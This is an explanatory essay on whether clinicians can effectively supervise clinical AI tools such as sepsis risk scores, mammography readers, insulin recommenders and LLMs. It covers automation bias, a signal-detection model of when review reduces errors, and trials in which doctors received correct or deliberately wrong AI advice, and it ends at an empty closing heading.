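# Human oversight of clinical AI: whether clinicians can supervise the tools they are given

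## What clinical AI does and what clinicians are asked to supervise

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score, a flagged image or a suggested dose. Early systems used rules that experts wrote by hand, such as warning a doctor who prescribed two drugs that interact. Most newer systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to the records or images of many past patients and then run it on those of new patients. The advice often helps. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the process of care and patients' outcomes.

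Clinical AI tools sometimes give wrong advice. Hospitals, regulators and developers mostly answer that a clinician will check the output before it affects the patient. This is called human oversight, which means that a person monitors an AI system and can reject, correct or stop what it does. The work varies greatly between tools because they differ in what they show the clinician and when.

### Four kinds of decision support

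A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. One of the best known in US hospitals predicts sepsis, and Epic supplies it with its electronic medical record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The second version of the model, described in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), uses 66 features of the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

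The same score can mean different things in different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the model at four US health systems and calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If both used these thresholds, a patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

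Image readers analyse scans, slides or video. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's four breast X-rays (mammograms), and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call her back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system called Vara MG. Employees of its maker, Vara, co-wrote the study. The software flags many exams in one of two ways. If it rates an exam as very unlikely to show cancer, it tags the exam "normal" in the worklist before the radiologist reads the images. If it rates an exam as highly suspicious, it waits until the radiologist has finished reading, and shows an alert only if the radiologist has found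 nothing. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. Among 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the AI viewer, this alert appeared in 2,233 exams. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer.

Other screening studies used similar software at different points in the process. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes one trial in which the software sorted exams into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two. In another study, it worked as an independent third reader. The two radiologists could not see its results, and any exam with a high enough score went to the consensus conference regardless of their assessments. In colonoscopy, the output arrives while the doctor is still moving the camera.

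A treatment recommender proposes what to do. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested one that proposes insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The software reads the patient's record, including the current insulin regimen, and calculates doses for the next 24 hours. In the trial, which randomised 149 patients at three hospitals in Shanghai, physicians reviewed and confirmed the doses on their morning rounds. Patients on the software's doses spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses came from senior endocrinologists, which met the trial's test for being no worse. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes another insulin recommender, with a dosing screen where the clinician could "adopt" or "reject"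 the proposed regimen.

The last kind answers questions. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces written answers. OpenEvidence, a service that runs on an LLM, is free to verified health professionals in the United States and Canada and earns its money from advertising. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), of the University of Toronto, reviewed it in *OpenEvidence*. The service responds only when a clinician types in a question, which can be in ordinary language and include details of the case. It then returns a summary with linked references.

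The answers also change. Martyniuk and McNeil asked its in-depth report feature the same question about cervical screening twice, about a month apart and from the same account. The first report had 13 references and the second 23. An LLM is awkward to supervise because an error can appear in any sentence, and a colleague who asks the same question next week may be checking a different text. *Promise or Precaution* (2026) lists hallucinations (invented statements that read like facts) and overconfidence among the general worries about LLMs in medicine.

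### How tools err and how clinicians err

Sensitivity and specificity measure the accuracy of a tool that flags patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

The sepsis model shows why a clinician needs to know both sensitivity and specificity, and why even both can mislead. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 1,049 of them with sepsis, during which the model ran in the background and clinicians saw none of its scores. At a threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62%, so the model flagged about 650 of the sepsis stays before sepsis began and gave no advance warning in the other 400 or so. The specificity was 87.6%, so the model also flagged 12.4% of the nearly 31,000 stays without sepsis. That is roughly 3,800 false alarms, or six for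 every true one. The rarer a condition is, the more false alarms a given specificity produces for each real case. When they scored each prediction separately instead of each stay, which is closer to how alerts reach a clinician, the ratio rose to 24 false alerts for every true one.

Clinicians can make mistakes with such tools through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides these mistakes into commission errors, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both kinds in an experiment with prescribing software, in which correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%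 and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

Omission errors look like the harder problem for oversight, because an alert at least gives the clinician something to disagree with. In the 400 or so Boston cases without advance warning, the score passed the threshold only when sepsis set in. No alert would have appeared before then, so a clinician who had come to depend on alerts would have had nothing to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that automation bias is apparently strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal.

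Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which the clinician rejects or ignores correct advice. Six false alarms for every real one could easily encourage it. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An override is any decision to act against the tool's output, and its quality depends on whether the clinician or the tool was right.

For this reason, we can learn very little from a count of overrides alone. In the insulin trial, physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). The doses may have been good, or the physicians may not have checked them carefully. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about risk scores, where close agreement between the score and the clinician's action can reflect either appropriate reliance or over-reliance.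 In the insulin trial, glucose results were about as good as under senior endocrinologists, which suggests that the physicians' reliance was appropriate. But eight rejections are far too few to show whether those physicians would have caught a dangerous dose.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

"Human oversight" covers at least three different activities, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

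In the strictest arrangement, called "human in the loop", a person approves each output before it takes effect. The insulin trial worked this way. This arrangement gives the clinician the most control over each patient's care, but it also takes the most time.

Alternatively, the software acts and people watch for exceptions, which Poursoltan and colleagues call human-on-the-loop. In one of their examples, a model starts outreach to high-risk patients by itself, and clinical staff later review the cases the system flags and a sample of the others. Safety then depends on whether the cases that need correcting reach a person in time.

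*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) argues that having clinicians review exceptions is the only workable option for AI that talks to patients between therapy sessions, because there are far too few clinicians to approve every message. The argument is weaker for hospital decision support, where a clinician is usually treating the patient anyway. It still applies in part, because a model that scores every patient every 15 minutes produces far more output than anyone could read, and the alert threshold already determines which exceptions a person sees.

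The remaining activity is reviewing aggregate performance, which means looking for patterns across many patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "systemic" oversight from real-time oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient is overseeing the tool in real time, while systemic oversight includes a system designer watching for drift (a change in a model's accuracy over time) and eventually retraining the model.

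A clinician cannot do that second job from the bedside. Someone who sees a handful of alerts per shift cannot tell a sensitivity of 62% from one of 50%, because nothing identifies the cases the software missed. Measuring sensitivity requires data on all patients, including those with no alert. Hospitals can collect this data before launch through silent deployment, as in the Boston study. The software runs and logs its outputs, but clinicians do not see them.

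A model's performance figures are harder to interpret once it is in use. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that if an alert leads to treatment that prevents the bad outcome, the prediction will look wrong in the records. A useful model can therefore seem to be getting worse.

A hospital can combine these activities, and the sensible mix depends on how serious an error would be. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) suggests that auditing afterward may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand.

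### Why a human check became the standard safeguard

The most obvious reason for human oversight is that every tool is wrong about some patients. In the German screening study, radiologists still read the exams that the software had tagged "normal". They sent 8,032 of them to the consensus conference, and 20 of those women had breast cancer. Without a human reader, those exams would have remained classified as normal. But radiologists had to call back 1,905 women from that group to find the 20 cancers.

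A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study of software that classifies polyps during colonoscopy. Experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When the two agreed, accuracy was 78.1%, a modest gain. The AI can also catch human errors. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human reviewers both extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the AI was correct in nearly half of the cases where they differed.

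Clinicians also have information that the software lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a discharge-planning algorithm which finds that a patient who cannot walk on level ground can go home and have physical therapy there. This may be reasonable given the data in the record, but the patient lives in a walk-up building, with stairs at the entrance and more to the bedroom. A nurse or doctor who has talked to the patient may well know this. Such missing information is probably the strongest case for a human check, since a more accurate model would not fix the problem unless somebody also recorded the stairs.

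Accountability is another reason for human oversight, since somebody has to answer for a medical decision and software cannot. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) presents human review as the way to keep responsibility for the final interpretation with the radiologist. In the focus groups behind *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (2025), some participants doubted that human decisions are any more reliable or transparent than the AI's, yet the clinician remained accountable. Janhonen and colleagues worry that when a vendor sells a product as decision support, busy clinicians will simply adopt whatever it recommends. They call this decision substitution and argue that it makes it impossible to assign responsibility for the result.

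Accountability is unlike the other two reasons for oversight, because a hospital can hold a clinician answerable for an AI's output even if the clinician notices nothing. To correct an error or add the missing fact about the stairs, the clinician has to notice that something is wrong or missing. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

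The presence of a clinician is therefore weak evidence that an AI tool is well supervised. Supervision also depends on whether clinicians can detect errors in the time they have and with the information in front of them, and whether they know what their profession, their employer and the law expect of them when they use these tools. It depends, too, on whether they or their hospitals can judge which tools to deploy.

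## What a clinician needs in order to catch an AI error

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. BMJ (2026) describes this approach as borrowed from engineering. Researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise automated systems in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Gaube and colleagues conclude from this work that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring and that their oversight can easily fail.

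### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and set out four conditions a person must meet to do that. The person must be able to change what the system does or the consequences (causal power). They must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it (epistemic access). They must be able to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive (self-control). And they must want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

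All four conditions are necessary, so more training does not make up for a missing stop button. Sterz and colleagues based this definition on argument rather than experiment, and they present it as one of several possible. Hospitals can still use it because staff can check each condition on a ward.

Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge condition into three questions: whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. For example, a nurse who gets a sepsis alert with a score of 41 could easily misread it as a 41% risk. If the screen does not show what raised the score, the nurse cannot tell whether it reflects a real change in the patient or a typing error in the record.

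Software can also hide a model's uncertainty. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of bone marrow samples, where the share of plasma cells helps doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A model might give a borderline cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being another type. If the software reports only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't see that the two probabilities were almost equal.

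Clinicians can usually ignore an AI's advice, but that may not be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system. A nurse can dismiss a false sepsis alert but usually cannot change the threshold that triggered it, so the alert may come back when the software recalculates the score. Clinicians also need to catch errors before the advice is carried out, because a doctor who spots a wrong insulin dose after the injection can only limit the damage.

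Attention fails in different ways in different jobs. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Ward staff have the opposite problem, because they are busy and the software keeps interrupting them. In the Boston sepsis study, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. If each alert took two minutes to check, staff would spend 50 minutes for every true alert and would be very tempted to take shortcuts.

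Clinicians need a motive to catch errors. Most want their patients to do well, but they have other goals too, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Clicking through alerts between other tasks is also neither motivating nor satisfying. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, suggests that work with both qualities could help overseers form the right intentions.

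Gaube and colleagues add that somebody has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. A doctor who simply finds a new risk score in the records system has had no such training, and medical school does not teach how a particular model tends to fail.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

The four conditions describe what a supervisor needs, but not how much good the supervision does. To assess that, it helps to treat the review as what Gaube and colleagues call a signal detection task. The clinician looks for signs that an output is wrong and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. The clinician can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one.

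A simple model needs three numbers: e, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong; h, the share of wrong outputs that the clinician rejects; and f, the share of correct outputs that the clinician rejects. Assume for now that rejecting a wrong output always fixes the error and rejecting a correct output always creates one.

Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 AI outputs and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. These rates are illustrative, and real ones vary with the tool and the task. If the AI's error rate is 8%, 80 outputs are wrong. The clinician catches 48 of them and misses 32, but also rejects 46 of the 920 right outputs. That makes 78 errors, two fewer than if the clinician had accepted every output.

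Now suppose the hospital buys a better tool, with an error rate of 2%, and the clinician is as skilled as before. Only 20 outputs are wrong, and the clinician catches 12 of them. But the clinician also rejects 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so their review raises the total from 20 errors to 57.

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs rejected | Errors with review |
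|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |

The general formula for the error rate with review is e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f. The first term is the errors that the clinician misses, and the second is the errors that the clinician adds. Review reduces the number of errors if this total is less than e, which simplifies to (1 − e)f < eh, or

e > f / (h + f).

With the rates above, the break-even point is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. Put another way, this clinician is 12 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, so review reduces errors only if the tool produces fewer than 12 right outputs for every wrong one.

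At an error rate of 2%, catching more of the AI's errors would not solve the problem. In 1,000 outputs, a clinician who rejected all 20 wrong ones would still reject 49 of the 980 right ones. A clinician who caught 60% of the wrong outputs would reject more wrong outputs than right ones only by rejecting fewer than about 1.2% of the right ones.

This apparent case for leaving good tools alone depends on counting every error as equally bad. Suppose that a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a needless override. Without review, the 2% tool's 20 errors do 200 units of harm. With review, the eight missed errors do 80 units and the 49 needless overrides do 49, for a total of 129, so oversight again reduces harm. The break-even error rate falls to f / (10h + f), or about 0.8%. For the 2% tool, review is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a needless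 override.

In the German breast screening study, radiologists made 94 needless call-backs for every cancer they found among the exams that the software had tagged "normal". Having radiologists check these exams could easily still be worth it, because a missed cancer can be fatal, while a needless call-back usually means more tests and a worrying wait. Counting errors alone would treat the two mistakes as equal and make the radiologists look much worse than the software.

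Signal detection theory treats a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones as separate from their threshold, which is how much doubt they need before they reject an output. If a hospital tells clinicians to be more vigilant and they become more suspicious, their threshold drops and they reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

The textbook version of the theory assumes that the signs of error follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the clinician in the example could raise h from 60% to about 81% only by letting f rise from 5% to 15%. With the 8% tool, this would roughly double the number of errors, from 78 to 154. But if missed errors are ten times as harmful, total harm would fall from 366 units to about 294. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on how harmful a missed error would be and on the tool's error rate, which a clinician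 on the ward often does not know. To catch more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, the clinician needs better information or more skill, which an instruction to be careful does not provide.

### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that every rejection reverses the outcome is the most obvious simplification. It roughly fits a yes-or-no question, such as whether to call a woman back, but it fits an insulin dose badly, because a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may replace it with another wrong one. But a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may order another test and find out that it was right, which takes time and money but does little harm.

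This model of oversight also assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. Gitau argues that often nobody does in bone marrow samples, where experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. Developers may settle such cases by majority vote, so the final labels don't show the disagreement. A tool that is 94% accurate by this standard agrees with the chosen labels 94% of the time, and a pathologist who overrides it may be siding with a reasonable minority of specialists.

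Real values of h and f are also averages, which can hide large differences between errors. A tenfold overdose is much easier to spot than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Gitau describes how a model could do well on typical plasma cells and fail on a variant that is most common in aggressive disease, where a correct answer matters most. And when the error is a missing alert, as it often was with the sepsis model in Boston, h may be close to zero.

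The values of h and f also change as the tool improves. As errors become rarer, the job becomes more like passive monitoring, which people do badly. Gitau adds that when software takes over routine slides, pathologists may lose the visual skill they need to notice its mistakes. If so, the example is too optimistic about the 2% tool, because the clinician would catch fewer than 60% of its errors.

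The model omits some of the benefits of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who overrides the software and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain it. If they fix the problem, one override can protect many later patients, but the model counts only the benefit to the first patient. The model also ignores the clinician's time, which counts against review because a hospital could use the hours spent checking 1,000 outputs for something else.

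### When the tool is more accurate than its supervisor

Developers often build medical AI to outperform human experts. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that hospitals then ask the same imperfect experts to oversee it. If the tool is better, it is fair to ask what the supervisor adds.

The best-known recent evidence is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 series of LLMs with physicians in six experiments. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed possible diagnoses at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission. Two other attending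 physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission, when the records held more information, o1 scored 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%. There were only 76 cases, so o1's lead over the better physician at admission was two patients. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, which makes all of these percentages less precise.

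The largest gap came from five written cases about how to manage a patient. o1-preview, an early version of o1, had a median score of 89%, and physicians with their usual reference sources scored 34%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published reply by allenlimd, argues that this 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. One plausible reason is that experts graded the answers against a list of points, which could favour a model that lists as many points as possible over a doctor who names only the next few steps.

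The study's preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The published title drops "superhuman", and the paper reports that o1-preview was not always clearly better than older models. For example, it did not list a significantly larger share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses than GPT-4 or the physicians did. These diagnoses matter most to a supervisor because mistakes in them do the most harm. Still, newer models have since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expected them to do at least as well, so the gap between AI and physicians may well be larger now.

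None of the physicians in the emergency experiment reviewed o1's answers, so it did not test oversight. But we can calculate what would have happened if the better physician had made a diagnosis at triage and replaced o1's answer whenever the two differed. Every final diagnosis would have been the physician's own, so o1's advantage would have been lost. Accuracy would have been 55.3%, about 12 points lower than o1 alone.

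But o1 also missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 triage cases (33%). A clinician who is less accurate than the tool can still improve on it by knowing which of its answers to doubt. Under the simple model, at this error rate, the clinician only needs to be about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In practice the ratio must be higher, because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

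To know which answers to doubt, a supervising doctor needs to know where the tool tends to fail, and the study provides little information about that. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that o1's errors might cluster among elderly patients, people who do not speak English, or people with unusual symptoms. The paper did not analyse whether they do, so nobody knows.

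Xing also noticed that in the management cases, physicians with access to an older model, GPT-4, scored 41%, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. He suggested that the doctors may have unconsciously deferred to it. This is possible, but the same paper reports a different pattern in a set of diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians who could use it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. If those doctors had deferred to GPT-4, they would have scored much closer to 92%, so they seem to have ignored a lot of good advice. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) starts from results like these, though it acknowledges that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

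The usual reply is that a doctor does much more than produce diagnoses from text. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, makes this case to Narang (2026) in the interview *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He says he examines patients, calls other people for information and hears the hesitation in a patient's voice, while LLMs are good at combining information that a physician has already gathered. The triage result fits this description, since o1 worked from what staff had written in the record. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about which patients need care first, where to send them and what to do immediately.

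I find this reply convincing, but it supports a narrower job than checking everything the AI says. Doctors who redo the tool's reasoning from the same notes are doing what the tool does best. They can catch errors the tool could not have avoided if they ask what the notes leave out, such as the stairs in the discharge example or something the patient said a minute ago. Such overrides should also be less likely to reject good advice, because they rest on a fact the tool did not have.

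Another option is to have the software check the clinician. Rodman thinks the most obvious use of this technology is to watch for signs that a doctor is going in the wrong direction, and to warn them or offer a second opinion. The German screening software already does something similar with the alerts it holds back until the radiologist has finished. The clinician still has to judge whether the warning is right, so h and f matter here too, but they have at least looked at the case before seeing the software's assessment.

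The other common reply is accountability, one of the original reasons for a human check. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, also in the Science Media Centre's collection, accepts that AI can support medical reasoning, but only within clinical systems with human oversight, safeguards and accountability.

This argument is weaker if the clinician cannot oversee the tool. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make an overseer morally responsible. On their account, a well-meaning doctor who had no way to recognise a bad output is not morally responsible for letting it through, even if the doctor is legally liable.

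## What experiments show about clinicians who receive AI advice

On a ward, nobody usually knows at the time which AI outputs are wrong, so it is hard to measure how many errors clinicians catch. Vignette studies can avoid this problem by having clinicians judge written patient cases whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers also choose who sees AI advice and, in some studies, whether that advice is right. They can then look for both mistakes a supervisor can make, following wrong advice and ignoring correct advice.

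### A trial with planted errors

The most direct test of whether doctors follow wrong advice from an LLM took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured automation bias among 44 physicians who used OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. They published the trial's protocol as *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

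Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual references. The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with errors planted in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

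Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These averages probably understate the harm done by each piece of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on cases without errors, the second group put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, or 54% if we use the adjusted gap instead of the raw one. On either estimate, wrong advice often misled these doctors, though not in most cases.

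The talk announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) presents the trial as showing that even AI-trained physicians are susceptible to automation bias. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. But every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

The announcement also describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but both groups in the trial had ChatGPT. This error matters because the main objection to the study centres on the lack of an unassisted group.

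### Wrong information or automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Clinicians show automation bias only if they scrutinise advice too little because it comes from a machine. If a laboratory mixed up two patients' blood samples, doctors who read the results would make more mistakes, but that would not show that they were biased towards laboratories.

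A group of physicians working without AI would have helped show how much of the gap between the two groups came from wrong advice doing harm and how much came from correct advice helping. If unaided physicians would have put the correct diagnosis first in 62% of the cases where the researchers planted errors, the same rate as the group given wrong advice, then the wrong advice did no harm compared with no advice, and the whole gap came from correct advice helping the other group. If unaided physicians would have been right 80% of the time, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

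Another trial by the same team suggests how much this could matter. LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, reports that 58 licensed physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. (The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, counts 60 physicians, all with AI training.) If the physicians in the planted-error trial would have scored near 43% without ChatGPT, then even the group with half of its advice corrupted did far better with it, scoring 73%. The comparison is loose because the cases and grading may have differed, but the planted-error trial cannot rule out this possibility.

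Comparison with an unaided group would still not isolate automation bias, because doctors also follow wrong advice from people. Researchers would need a further group that received the same wrong recommendations under a different label, such as the opinion of a senior colleague. Automation bias would be the extent to which doctors followed the advice more often when it was attributed to the AI. If they followed it just as often when it was attributed to the colleague, the trial would have measured their trust in plausible advice in general.

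For a hospital trying to prevent misdiagnoses, it matters whether doctors place special trust in machines or accept any confident, well-written opinion. Teaching them to be wary of LLMs could work well in the first case but would do much less in the second. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises a piece in which Rodman and Zwaan also argue for asking whether the clinician and the AI together perform better than human reasoning alone. Answering that question also requires a group of clinicians working unaided.

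### Other experiments with wrong advice

Some other studies do have a baseline, and they suggest that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI recommendations also reduced clinicians' accuracy.

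In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answers with its own errors left in. When GPT-4 gave only one diagnosis and it was wrong, the radiologists submitted it in 25% to 31% of cases. When it gave a ranked list of five and the first was wrong, they submitted that first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

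Not all of those matches show deference, since some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the advice. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's single diagnosis were 5.0 percentage points more accurate overall than the control group (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), although that diagnosis was wrong in a quarter of cases. Correct advice probably offset the harm from wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. To build the radiologists' trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

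| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no unaided group. But if the wrong suggestions had done no harm, inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been right about these mammograms only a fifth of the time, which is hard to believe even for a scale on which experts sometimes disagree. Experience clearly helped, but the very experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

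### When doctors do not benefit from good advice

Before the trial in Pakistan, much of the concern about LLMs in diagnosis was that they helped doctors so little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) started this discussion with a trial that ran in November and December 2023. The result is now dated because the trial used GPT-4 and 14 of its 50 US physicians had used ChatGPT once or never.

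Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of the physicians access to ChatGPT on top of their usual references and told the other half not to use LLMs. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the physicians filled in a form with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part of the form.

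Brodeur and colleagues also report median scores of 76% for physicians using GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The estimated difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly help, but the trial does not prove that it was useless. Goh and colleagues planned the sample size to detect a difference of 8 points, and the confidence interval just reaches 8. Results for the final diagnosis alone were slightly more promising. The odds of an at least partly correct answer were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, although this interval (0.9 to 4.0) also includes no effect.

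The gap between 92% and 76% suggests that the physicians ignored correct answers, but they may not have seen the answers that scored 92%. Although every physician whose transcript survived had used the model, the physicians wrote their own prompts. For the GPT-4-alone comparison, the researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and entered it with the full case and all the questions. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference in prompting could explain the gap.

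The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because an LLM can list findings for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case has to decide how much to type. The 92% is based on only 18 answers, three for each case, and the interval for GPT-4's lead over the control group runs from 2 to 30 points. Under-reliance is still probably part of the explanation, but confirming this would require counting the cases in which ChatGPT gave a physician the right diagnosis and the physician submitted a different one.

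Goh's group then tested decisions about what to do for a patient, in a trial described in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to Bokov and colleagues, the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. This fits the management scores in Brodeur and colleagues' paper, where physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone.

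These results look different from the null result in diagnosis, and a later trial adds to the evidence that doctors can use an LLM's help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 that they had customised for joint work. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% with it, compared with 75% without.

### What the reviews can and cannot settle

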